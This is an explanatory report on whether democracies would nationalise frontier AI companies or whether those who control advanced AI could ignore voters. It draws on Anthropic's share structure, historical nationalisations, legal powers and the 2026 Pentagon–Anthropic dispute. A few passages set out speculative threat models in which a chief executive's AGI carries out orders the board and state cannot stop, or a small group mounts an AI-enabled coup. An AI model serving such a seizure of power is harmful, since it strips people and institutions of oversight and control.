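# Would democracies nationalise advanced AI, or would those who control it ignore the voters?

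## What are the two outcomes, and how can they be told apart?

Nationalisation transfers ownership or decisive control of a firm or industry from private holders to the state. In June 2026 two American politicians from opposite camps supported partial nationalisation of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill that would give the public a 50% stake in the largest of these companies, the Financial Express reported in *Tech layoffs are surging. Now 69% Americans want AI firms to share*. President Donald Trump spoke favourably of partial government ownership, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*.

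Other writers on AI fear the reverse. People who control a system that can do most jobs, and much of the work of soldiers, may no longer depend on workers, taxpayers and recruits. They could then ignore what the population wants.

In an imaginary country, one company holds an AI system that does most of the paid work. Hospitals, factories and ministries rent it. Most adults have no job, and the profits go to the shareholders. Seven voters in ten want a share of the income, and want the company to stop selling the police a service that tracks everyone's movements. They might elect a legislature that takes over the company, and a new board might then end the tracking and pay out the income. Or the head of the company might refuse, and still be refusing ten years and three elections later. The state could also take over the company but keep the tracking because ministers find it useful. Or the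 company could stay in private hands, but pay a heavy new tax and drop the police contract because a law requires it to.

### What a frontier developer holds

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Its main asset is its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. Weights are files, and *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that, unlike nuclear capability, they can spread around the world within hours. A government that occupied a developer's offices could therefore never be certain it held the only copy.

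The computers are harder to hide and far more expensive. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to paying for computing power years ahead. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus the company filed before selling shares to the public, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, about six times the $131 billion the company has on hand. Anyone who took over the company would also take on these commitments.

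The staff also have influence, because they know how to train the next model and can resign. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* makes this point about China, where a nationalised developer that lost its best researchers could fall behind even with privileged access to state computers. Finally, a developer's contracts with customers, governments and the cloud companies that host its models give outsiders some influence over what it does.

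### Shares, votes and the people an AI system obeys

A share is part of the ownership of a company, and it normally entitles the holder to some of the profits and a vote. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires and can dismiss the chief executive. However, a company may issue shares with very unequal votes. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

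Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each but together make up only 49.9% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a single Class F share carries the other 50.1%. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through a separate company in which each continuing founder has one vote. Another single share, Class T, lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five independent trustees, elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' votes still count for the remaining directors and for shareholder proposals, as The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains. Formally, then, the trust has more power over the board than the founders do. But Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run the company indefinitely, and that together with the employees they can overrule the trust.

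If a public fund bought half of the Class A shares, it would collect half of whatever those shares earn, but it would cast just under 25% of the votes on general matters and could not choose the directors whom the trust elects. A statute could rewrite these rights, so the wording of a nationalisation law may matter more than the percentage of shares it transfers to the public. The economist Cecilia Rikap has made the general point that ownership does not equal control, and Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* builds on that point.

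Votes and board decisions have force only as long as people and machines carry them out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual task that people can. It argues that by default the AGI would follow either the chief executive or the company's formal governance. Even in the second case, the chief executive might outwit the board, collude with it, or begin to ignore it once the AGI was running. This is conjecture, because no AI has yet been in that position, but it shows why share ownership is a poor guide to who is in charge. The controller of an AI system is the person or group whose decisions the system and its operators in fact carry out, even if someone else legally owns it.

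In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) offer a usable test of control, which is whether identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop the action in time to change the outcome. They observe that the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it are today held by different parties.

### Full nationalisation, soft nationalisation and public stakes

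In a full nationalisation, the state acquires the whole firm or decisive control over it. In a soft nationalisation, state control grows through contracts, orders, licences, security rules or part-ownership, without the state buying or seizing the whole firm. The Cairo Review treats seizure as the far end of a continuum and argues that it is more useful to ask who has custody of a model, who may release it, who gets access, and who makes the final decision. In mid-2026, for instance, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a model that Anthropic had judged ready for release, while the company remained in private hands.

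Soft nationalisation becomes nationalisation proper when the company can no longer refuse, so that the state's decisions on training, release and use routinely prevail. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses a wider definition that includes subsidies, export controls, dependence on government purchases and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. That definition is too wide to be of much use here, because almost any industrial policy would count as nationalisation. A state can remove a company's ability to refuse without buying anything. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a government project that monopolises the necessary computers. Nobody else could then train a frontier model, and the result would resemble nationalisation although every company kept its owners.

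A state can also own shares in an AI company without controlling it. A public stake is a holding of shares by the state or a public fund, with or without votes. The usual vehicle is a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund that holds assets for the public. Alaska's fund, for example, invests income from natural resources and pays eligible residents a dividend. Kalash recommends a similar fund for AI, separate from the ministries that regulate and buy AI, with its votes capped or suspended. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has floated a smaller transfer in which leading AI companies would give a US fund 5% of their equity, according to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Such funds face conflicting aims. The research group Windfall Trust, quoted in the Financial Express, notes that a fund seeking the best return for citizens might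 buy into a foreign AI company, while a fund seeking influence over AI would have to invest at home.

A government's decision to take control is also separate from voters' demand for it. In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults by the polling firm Verasight (2026), 69% supported making AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund, and 81% supported a federal power to block the release of risky systems. But governments may act for other reasons. The Cairo Review lists four developments, none of them an election result, that could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. If officials took over a developer in a military emergency, a democracy would have nationalised AI, but it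 would still be unclear whether voters had any say over what the state then did with it.

### Unresponsive rule

Responsiveness is the degree to which policy changes when the population's preferences change. Rule is unresponsive if the controller can disregard what most people want and keep power. This is hard to see from outside because it depends on what the controller is able to do. A generous controller might pay everyone a handsome income for decades, and policy would match public opinion the whole time. The rule would still be unresponsive if the controller could stop the payments at any time and nobody could do anything about it.

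Working democracies also produce unpopular policies, so an unpopular AI policy doesn't by itself show that those in control are ignoring the voters. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll in which half of the voters thought that AI was moving too fast. A government that leaves the pace alone may expect people to vote on other issues. The legislature may also be slow, or a court may block a popular measure. In a working democracy, voters can still remove the officials responsible, and the new officials' orders take effect.

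AI puts that last step in doubt. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes an optimistic case in which governments keep enough AI under their own control, or rival companies hold one another in check, so that nobody can overthrow the state. Then "normal democratic rules would still apply", and voters could tax the new fortunes. The personal essay *liberty by design up to speed version* describes a pessimistic case. Companies, governments and armies now fail if the people in them walk out, but once machines do the work, power may rest with the leaders alone. Strikes and resignations are forms of popular leverage, which here means everything the population can withhold or impose to make rulers heed it, including votes, taxes, military service and protest. Unresponsive rule could result from the slow loss of this leverage or from an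 AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power using AI in place of the human supporters it would otherwise need.

### Four combinations

Control of AI may be public or private, and either kind may be responsive or unresponsive to voters, which gives four combinations. The examples come from oil, hypothetical cases and present-day AI, because no country yet has an AI system that does most of the country's work.

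| | Responsive | Unresponsive |
|---|---|---|
| **Public control** | Norway's oil wealth, under an elected parliament | China's AI companies, under the direction of a party that voters cannot remove |
| **Private control** | AI companies in the European Union, under liability law that elected legislators can change | A chief executive whose AGI carries out orders that neither board nor state can stop |

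Norway is a common comparison for a country that lives on AI income. The state takes most of the profit from the country's oil, and the parliament that decides how to spend the money is elected every four years.

China's leading AI companies are largely private, but officials guide them through model registration, state purchasing, the allocation of computing power and party channels, which the Cairo Review calls "state steering". China belongs under public control because the table is organised by control, not ownership. Its leaders may well respond to public anger when they fear unrest, so "unresponsive" is a matter of degree, but no national election can replace them.

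The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which Kalash cites, is a modest example. It covers software, including AI systems, and holds producers liable for harm without proof of fault. The directive shows that legislators can bind private developers, but it does not show whether they acted because a majority asked them to.

No frontier developer is in the position of the chief executive in the last cell. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* accuses AI companies of already deploying dangerous technology without the people's consent. That complaint may be fair, but the Fable 5 restriction suggests that officials can still interrupt a developer when they choose to.

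The title of this report names two of the four outcomes. People who hope that a democracy will nationalise AI usually have the Norwegian case in mind, and people who fear that its controllers will ignore the voters usually picture the chief executive. A country could instead end up with private companies that obey tax and safety laws, or with a state that owns the AI and does as it likes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that concentrating power in companies and concentrating it in the state look different but both leave individuals with less agency. Jacobin, a socialist magazine sympathetic to public ownership, takes a similar view and says the belief that state control will by itself express the popular will "borders on pure fantasy".

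### What would count as evidence

The best evidence comes from disagreements, because an order to do what the developer would have done anyway does not show who is in control. A developer has been nationalised if the state can appoint most of its board or dismiss its chief executive, or if the state regularly gets its way on training, release or use when the developer objects. A single order that the developer obeys under protest is evidence of soft nationalisation. A block of non-voting shares, however large, is only a public stake.

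A takeover counts as the democratic outcome in the title only if it can be traced to the voters, either because candidates campaigned on it or because legislators acted after public opinion shifted. A change of government some years later must also change what the AI does. Until that is observed, the case could belong in either of the two public cells.

Unresponsive rule takes more evidence to establish. A large majority must have wanted something specific for years, and people must have used their leverage, yet policy must not have changed and the controller must still be in place. The clearest sign would be an election result, a statute or a final court ruling that the people running an AI system ignored without consequences. A gap between a poll and the law is much weaker evidence. No stock had been transferred by October 2026 despite 69% support in Verasight's poll, but four months is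 a short time for any legislature, and the respondents had not yet had a national election in which to press the demand.

Evidence that those who control AI respond to voters should meet the same standard. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that if nobody has ever used or tested a power to stop an AI system, that power "is a claim, not a fact". The same is true of a company's or a minister's promise to respect the voters. The promise becomes more credible once public demand has made the company or minister give up something valuable that they wanted to keep.

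## When have democratic governments taken over whole industries?

Elected governments have taken over railways, telephones, coal mines, steelworks, banks and atomic energy, and have usually paid the owners. The United States has done this more often than its reputation suggests. Hanna, who advocates public ownership, documents the American cases in *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009*. His summary on the history website Bunk covers takeovers from the railways in 1917 to the car makers in the 2000s, including hundreds of companies during and after the Second World War. The useful details for AI are what triggered each takeover, what the owners received, how it ended, and whether voters had asked for it.

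### The American railways, 1917–1920

The United States entered the First World War in April 1917, and by the end of that year traffic heading for the Atlantic ports had brought the railways close to collapse. Janson and Yoo explain in *The Wires Go to War* (2013) that years of bad management and tight limits on rates had already weakened the companies. According to Financial History (2024), federal regulators advised Congress either to suspend most antitrust laws, so that the railways could run as one organisation, or to take over the railways. On 26 December President Woodrow Wilson took possession of them under a wartime clause in the army funding act of 1916.

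The railway companies kept their property and received rent for it. A March 1918 law tied the rent to each company's average operating income over three earlier years, and required federal control to end within 21 months of the peace. William McAdoo, the Treasury secretary, ran the system. He raised rates by 28%, increased wages and extended the eight-hour day to all rail workers, but the railways still ran a large deficit.

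After the war McAdoo asked Congress for five more years of federal control because he doubted that private owners would make the huge investments the railways needed, as Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways* recounts. The rail unions went further, and their lawyer, Glenn Plumb, proposed that the government buy the railways at a fair value, subject to court review, and hand them to a corporation run jointly by government, managers and employees. Profits would pay off the public bonds, lower rates and raise wages, according to the encyclopedia entry *Plumb Plan*. The Harvard Crimson's *The Plumb Plan* (1919) objected that political parties would fight for control of the railways and their jobs, and that workers would set their own pay at taxpayers' expense. The bill to enact Plumb's plan failed.

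Shippers did more than the railways' owners to end federal control. Janson and Yoo note that the companies were in no hurry to get their lines back, since the wartime administration had allowed higher rates than the peacetime regulator. The unions were content too. The shippers, who had paid for all this, found allies in the House of Representatives. Federal control ended on 1 March 1920, after 26 months. Congress gave the companies loans and a six-month guarantee, according to the encyclopedia entry *Transportation Act of 1920*, and Janson and Yoo add a two-year guarantee of a 5.5% return on investment.

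Accounts differ on how well the government ran the railways. The same entry calls their condition in 1920 deplorable, while EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* points to new locomotives and better facilities. Martorelli (2024) judges the experiment reasonably successful, but the government did not repeat it on that scale in the Second World War.

### Telephones and telegraphs, 1918–1919

The telephone companies were in no such trouble. But telegraph operators had threatened to strike, and the Postmaster General, Albert Burleson, strongly supported public ownership. He told Congress that government control would protect military messages from spies. The president of Western Union, a leading telegraph company, saw no need for it. The House approved the resolution authorising the takeover by 222 votes to 4 after its supporters produced a letter from Wilson. They had to promise that control would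 end with the war, and Wilson gave assurances that he would use the power only if the telegraph workers struck. He signed the resolution on 16 July 1918 and used the power six days later, although the union had already called off its strike.

Burleson had nobody who could run a telephone network, so he told every manager and operator to stay in their jobs and report to the same superiors as before. He later handed operations to a board of industry executives. Janson and Yoo conclude that the takeover was closer to a change of management than a change of ownership. AT&T, the largest telephone company, benefited from it. The government guaranteed its dividend of eight dollars a share and bore the risks of running the system. Burleson also pressed competing companies to merge and approved 34 consolidations, which helped AT&T move back towards the monopoly it had lost.

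Burleson's increases added roughly $50 million to telephone bills, although supporters of public ownership had expected a service without profits to be cheaper. The Treasury still paid just over $13 million to cover the losses. By mid-1919 AT&T, its smaller rivals, the state regulators and the operators' unions all wanted private control back. The government gave up control on 31 July 1919, a year after taking it, and proposals to nationalise the telephone never regained much support.

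The Navy, which had run American radio during the war, also failed to persuade Congress to make its control permanent. Its main worry was that British interests controlled the leading radio company, American Marconi. It therefore approached General Electric about forming a new private company, RCA, whose charter allowed only American directors and limited foreign shareholdings to 20%. American Marconi transferred its assets to RCA in exchange for shares, which put the industry under American control without the Navy owning it.

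The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the history of American communications to argue against public stakes in AI companies, because officials and favoured firms end up protecting one another from competition. Burleson's mergers fit that argument well. But most of the institute's examples concern the licensing and price regulation of private companies, so they count against heavy regulation of AI at least as much as against public ownership.

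### Atomic energy, 1946–1954

Atomic energy is the closest technological precedent for nationalising advanced AI, because it was new, dangerous and dependent on a few experts. It is an odd case of nationalisation, though, because the US government had owned nearly all of it from the start. The army had built the atomic bomb in secret with about $2 billion of public money. In 1945 it was still undecided whether soldiers, civilians or companies should control the technology in peacetime.

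The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and gave it ownership of all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and of nearly all the plants that produced it. The Act banned patents on atomic weapons and provided compensation for the few private holders who lost patents or material. It also made information about weapons and fissionable material secret by default, whoever produced it. A physicist who left the programme could not lawfully share that information with a new employer. The commission used contractors to run some of its facilities, with the University of California managing the Los Alamos laboratory and General Electric and Union Carbide running production plants.

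Scientists lobbied hard for civilian control of atomic energy, but the question did not decide any national election. Congress loosened the government's monopoly in 1954 because it wanted private companies to help develop nuclear power stations. A new Atomic Energy Act let them own reactors under licence, but the government remained the sole owner of the fuel until 1964, and it has kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons.

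### Election promises in Britain and France

The British Labour Party's 1945 manifesto promised public ownership of fuel and power, inland transport, and iron and steel. Labour won a large majority and nationalised all of these industries. The coal mines passed to a public board on 1 January 1947, and the railways followed a year later. Both industries had been under government direction during the war and were worn out by the end of it. A tribunal valued the collieries at about £165 million, and railway shareholders received government stock in line with the market price of their shares. Polls from the time suggest that voters cared more about housing, so they accepted these takeovers as part of Labour's wider programme. The mines and railways stayed public for nearly half a century, until Conservative governments sold them in the 1990s.

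Steel was more profitable and its owners fought harder. The Labour government expected the unelected House of Lords to obstruct the bill, so it cut the Lords' power to delay legislation from two years to one. It also agreed to put off the takeover until after the next election. Labour won that election in 1950 by a handful of seats and took over the companies in February 1951. The Conservatives, who had promised to reverse the takeover, won in October 1951 and began selling the companies to private owners in 1953. Labour nationalised most of the industry again in 1967, and the Conservatives privatised it in 1988.

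France nationalised coal, gas, electricity and its four largest commercial banks just after the Second World War. Hajdari, in *Public ownership of AI?*, sees a similar logic in the AI debate, which is also about who should benefit from an essential technology. The comparison is weaker on industrial structure, because the French state was combining some 200 electricity generating companies and 1,150 distributors, while frontier AI is already concentrated in a few companies.

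The second French wave of nationalisations followed François Mitterrand's victory in the presidential election of May 1981. His programme promised to nationalise leading industrial groups and the banks, and his Socialist Party won the parliamentary election a month later. The Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, accepted the principle but rejected the first compensation formula as unfair to shareholders. Parliament then offered them better terms, payable in bonds, and the state took over five industrial groups, more than thirty banks and two financial companies under a law of February 1982. The right won the parliamentary election of 1986 and started selling the companies that year.

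### The bank rescues of 2008

In 2008 the British and American governments took over financial companies they had never planned to own. Britain nationalised Northern Rock, a failing mortgage lender, in February, under a law that Parliament passed within days. An independent valuer later decided the shareholders were owed nothing. In October the British government agreed to put new capital into larger banks, and its holding in one of them, RBS, later rose above 80%. The government did not sell its last RBS shares until 2025.

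In September 2008 the American government took control of AIG, an insurer, and of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which back a large part of the country's mortgages. It acquired rights to just under 80% of each. In October Congress authorised $700 billion for further rescues, and the Treasury used part of it to buy shares in hundreds of banks. Most of these shares paid dividends but carried almost no votes, so they did not give the government control of the banks. The Treasury sold its last AIG shares in 2012, but Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still under federal control more than fifteen years after the rescue.

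Voters did not ask for any of this. The House of Representatives rejected the first version of the $700 billion bill after many constituents called to oppose it, then passed a revised version four days later as markets fell. Much of the anger was about helping bankers, so it does not show that people objected to public ownership itself.

Governments can also use emergency holdings for purposes beyond the original one. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, cite the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, which President Herbert Hoover's administration created in 1932 for economic relief. Franklin Roosevelt's administration then used it to build housing, energy projects and war industries. Wilkins and Tucker hope a future government will make similar use of the company stakes the Trump administration has acquired since 2025.

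### Sweden's wage-earner funds, 1975–1991

All of these takeovers happened quickly. Sweden considered a gradual transfer of ownership that would have taken decades, and its wage-earner funds are the closest precedent for a public fund that holds shares in AI companies.

From the 1950s, Swedish unions sought similar wages for similar work, whatever a company's profits. Weak companies had to improve or close, while strong exporters paid less than they could have afforded and kept the difference as extra profit. In August 1975, the union economist Rudolf Meidner and two colleagues, Anna Hedborg and Gunnar Fond, proposed to recover that difference for workers as a group. Under their plan, as Westerberg (2022) describes it in *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*, companies with more than 50 or 100 employees would issue new shares worth 10–20% of their profits every year to union-controlled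 funds. The cash would stay in the company and the old owners would keep their shares, but those shares would make up a shrinking part of the total.

If a company's yearly profits equalled 10% of its market value, the 20% rate would require it to issue new shares worth 2% of its value each year. The old owners' portion would shrink by about 2% a year and fall to half after roughly 34 years. If profits were 15% of market value, it would fall to half after about 23 years. New Politics' *Why no socialism in Sweden?* gives a range of 20 to 35 years. Meidner was open about the aim, saying that influence and control had proved insufficient and that the old owners would lose their power only when they lost ownership.

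The main trade union confederation endorsed the plan in 1976, but the leaders of the Social Democrats, the party allied with the unions, thought it too radical. The funds became a major issue in that year's election and helped put the party out of government for the first time since 1936, according to nordics.info's *Wage earner funds in Sweden, 1960s & 70s*. By 1981 the party had dropped the compulsory share issues. The funds would instead buy shares on the stock market, with money from a tax on profits and a small payroll levy.

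Employers campaigned against even this version. Between September 1981 and August 1982, opposition in the polls rose from 38% to 57% and support fell from 27% to 15%. The Social Democrats won the 1982 election anyway, because voters ranked the funds only sixth among the issues and cared most about jobs and the economy. In October 1983 at least 75,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Parliament passed the law that December.

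Sweden's law on wage-earner funds created five regional funds and gave union representatives seven of the nine seats on each board. No fund could hold more than 8% of the votes in a listed company, and the funds would receive no new money after 1990. At the end of 1991 the funds together owned 2.6% of the Stockholm stock market. Pontusson and Kuruvilla (1992), in *Swedish wage-earner funds*, found that the funds had generally met their financial targets but had given workers little influence over companies. Westerberg, who studied the funds through to their end, finds that they slightly missed those targets, largely because share prices fell in 1990 and 1991.

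A centre-right government won the 1991 election, and its first bill abolished the funds. The government divided their assets between research foundations and new venture capital companies, partly so that a later Social Democratic government could not reassemble them. One of those companies, Bure, became a major investor in private hospitals and schools.

Jacobin's *Fifty Years Ago, Sweden Charted a Path to Socialism* (2025) blames "terrified elites" for the plan's defeat and still recommends it as a blueprint. The employers' campaign probably did move opinion, as Westerberg also thinks. But only about a quarter of Swedes supported the funds even before support fell in 1982, and the party's leaders had removed the most radical part of the plan. An elected government enacted the transfer against majority opinion, and a later one undid it.

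The slow pace of Meidner's original plan was a weakness. Sweden then held elections every three years, so the plan would have had to survive between seven and twelve of them before the funds owned half of the economy's large companies. Senator Sanders's proposal for AI companies would transfer half of the shares at once. That would avoid exposing an unfinished transfer to repeated elections, but it would give the owners strong reason to fight it from the first day.

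### What oil nationalisations show about windfalls

Oil provides much better evidence on windfalls. In *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector* (2011), Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin studied takeovers of foreign-owned oil companies around the world between 1960 and 2006. Private oil companies tend to be more efficient than state ones, so a government ought to gain more by leaving them in place and taxing them heavily when prices rise. Guriev and colleagues wanted to explain why governments so often seize them instead.

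In this model, no outside authority can enforce a deal between the government and the oil company, so the government cannot bind itself to leave the oil fields alone and the company cannot bind itself to pay very high taxes. They keep to the deal only because they expect to gain from future cooperation. When the oil price is unusually high, the fields are worth more to the government today than the taxes an efficient company would pay later. The government then takes the fields, even though this wastes some of their value.

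To test the model, Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin extended an existing dataset of expropriations and compared it with how far the oil price stood above its long-run trend and how strong each country's political institutions were. They measured institutions by the limits on the chief executive's power and the level of democracy. Their VoxEU summary, *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, counts 73 nationalisations from 1960 to 2002, most of them in the 1970s, when oil was expensive. Governments were more likely to nationalise when prices were high and institutions were weak. An earlier version of the study, *Determinants of Expropriation in the Oil Sector* (2008), reported that the result also held with country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at different times, so permanent differences between countries, such as geography, cannot explain it.

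Most of these seizures took place outside established democracies, so they are limited evidence of what Washington or London would do about AI. The finding on institutions suggests that a windfall alone will rarely lead a democracy with strong courts and a strong legislature to seize a company. Britain, for instance, responded to high energy prices in 2022 with an extra tax on oil and gas profits and left the producers in private hands. But the study counted forced takings from foreign owners, so it does not show that strong institutions prevent compensated purchases like those in Britain and France. Foreign oil companies also had no votes in the countries where they drilled, whereas American AI companies have American shareholders, employees and lobbyists.

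The logic of the bargain applies to AI better than the numbers do. People have less reason to want ownership if they trust the state to collect taxes from AI companies for decades, but taking shares early looks safer if they expect the companies to become powerful enough to avoid those taxes.

### Which triggers recur, and who was behind them?

| Case | Trigger | Legal form | Owners received | Duration and end | Main driver |
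|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways | War and congestion | Possession under a war statute | Rent based on past income | 26 months; Congress refused to extend control | Officials |
| US telephones and telegraphs | War and fear of a strike | Possession under a war statute | Guaranteed returns | 12 months; Congress ended it | Officials |
| US atomic energy | War and security | State monopoly by statute | Compensation for patents and materials | 8 years, until private reactors became legal | Officials and scientists |
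| British coal and railways | Election promise, worn-out industries | Purchase by statute | Government stock | Nearly 50 years; privatisation | Voters, through a manifesto |
| British steel | Election promise | Purchase by statute | Government stock | About 2 years; new government began sales | Voters, in both directions |
| French groups and banks | Election promise | Purchase by statute | Bonds | About 4 years; new government began sales | Voters, in both directions |
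| US and UK banks | Insolvency or fear of it | New shares, some full takeovers | Diluted shares or nothing | Mostly sold within 2 to 17 years | Officials |
| Swedish wage-earner funds | Windfall profits | Share purchases with tax money | Market price | 8 years; new government abolished them | Unions and the governing party |

War set off three of the eight takeovers, and an election promise led to another three. Officials drove four, and there is a good case that voters drove three, all in Britain and France after the left won elections. These are famous cases rather than a random sample, and a fuller list of wartime seizures would further raise the share driven by officials.

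A windfall produced only Sweden's small and short-lived funds. This matters for AI because the popular case for a public stake is largely a demand to share in a windfall. The other triggers could still apply. For example, if Anthropic's income fell far short of what it had committed to spend on computing, a government might rescue it for the same reasons that governments rescued banks, and the public would then own the company when its shares were worth least.

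The railway and telephone laws both tied wartime control to the peace, and once the fighting stopped, Burleson and McAdoo could not persuade Congress to keep it. A race between countries to build better AI has no equivalent of an armistice, so a law that limited emergency control to the duration of the race might never expire, and a fixed end date would be a stronger limit.

### Mines cannot resign

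AI researchers can leave when the owner changes, whereas a coal mine stays where it is and a railway is of little use anywhere else. Some earlier takeovers also depended on skilled people. Burleson kept everybody in place and let the industry run itself, which preserved the service but left him with little control. The Atomic Energy Commission relied on secrecy law and on contractors that scientists were willing to work for. Sweden's funds struggled to hire good staff because the business world shunned anyone who worked for them, and the first head of the northern fund received anonymous hate mail.

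Public anger can make it hard for a government-owned company to pay what it must to keep skilled staff. In March 2009, when the US government owned nearly 80% of AIG, the insurer paid about $165 million in bonuses to keep staff in the division whose trades had ruined it. The public was furious, and within days the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%, though the bill never became law. A nationalised AI company would have to pay its best researchers far more than any civil servant earns, and elected politicians would have to defend those salaries.

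However, data centres and their power supplies are nearly as hard to move as a mine, and researchers need them to do their work. If the state took over one developer, its staff could join a nearby rival. If it took over all of them, staff who wanted to leave would have to go abroad, and they could resume their work only in a country with enough chips and electricity.

The pace of technological change is a more serious difference. Janson and Yoo conclude that government operation works best when technology is fairly stable, risks are well understood and the service needs little new investment. Frontier AI meets none of these conditions. Atomic energy did not meet them in 1946 either, yet the US government developed new weapons and submarine reactors during its monopoly. But it was its own customer and did not have to beat commercial rivals. After 26 months of federal control, the railway companies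 got back much the same track they had handed over. A 26-month-old AI model is far behind the best, so a government that took over a developer would soon own little of value unless it retained the researchers and kept paying for new computers.

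## What legal powers could a government use to take control of an AI company?

Most frontier developers are American, so American law largely determines how a government could take control of one. The table lists seven routes, roughly in order of force. Officials can combine them, as they did in 2026.

| Route | What the president can do alone | What Congress must pass | What courts can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
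| Buying shares | Very little | Funding, and a law allowing the purchase of a company | Spending without authority |
| Shares in exchange for support | Negotiate, if an existing fund allows it | Any new funding | Deals without a legal basis, if someone has the right to sue |
| Contract terms | Choose suppliers and set terms | Nothing new | Punishment for speech, and bans that exceed the statute |
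| Licences and security rules | Control exports and classify government information | A licence to train or release models | Rules that exceed the statute |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first | Periodic renewal | Orders outside the Act |
| Taking property | Almost nothing | A law authorising it, and the money | Seizure without authority; courts can also set the price |
| Tax paid in shares | Nothing | A tax law | A tax that is really a taking, or that breaks the rule on direct taxes |

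### Buying shares, or trading support for them

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, so the Treasury could in principle buy them on the stock market if Congress approved. Agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated, and since 1945 they have needed a law specifically allowing them to acquire a company to do government work.

Buying the shares offered in the IPO would not give a government control either. Anthropic offered 980 million shares, according to Marketplace's *Anthropic unseats SpaceX as biggest IPO ever* (2026). That is about 5% of the company, and the founders' Class F share, which carries most of the general votes, is not for sale.

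In August 2025 the Trump administration acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel without a new law. It exchanged $8.9 billion in grants that Congress had already funded for shares. The stake did not give the government control of Intel, because it took no board seat and agreed to vote with the company's board on most matters. The Cairo Review sees the deal as a precedent for AI companies.

Two months earlier the administration had gained real control over U.S. Steel without buying anything. It let Japan's Nippon Steel acquire the company only in exchange for a golden share, a single share whose holder can veto certain decisions. The president can now block the company from closing some plants or moving its headquarters. But his bargaining power came from a law on foreign takeovers, which would be little use against an American developer with American owners.

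Shareholders have struggled to undo such deals. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had acted unlawfully when it demanded shares in AIG in exchange for its 2008 rescue loan, but he awarded no money because the shares would have been worthless without the loan. Two years later an appeals court threw out the ruling, holding that only AIG could bring the claim. An AI developer that urgently needed cash, electricity or federal land might have to accept a similar bargain.

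### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The executive can set the terms on which it buys AI without a new law. In 2026 it used this power in its most serious conflict so far with a frontier developer. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. The terms of use ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or switch off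 a model once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to direct lethal weapons and that existing laws were not written for the kinds of surveillance AI would make possible. He also offered to help the military switch to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought that no supplier should have a veto over the military, and in January 2026 he ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

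Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If Amodei refused, the Pentagon would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on emergency supplies, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

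Amodei refused. On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. He wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the destiny of the armed forces.

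The Pentagon relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of the defence code lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems if an adversary might sabotage them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader because it covers manipulation of a product by anyone. On 9 March Anthropic filed two lawsuits, challenging the use of Section 3252 before Judge Lin in California and the use of the 2018 Act in the federal appeals court in Washington.

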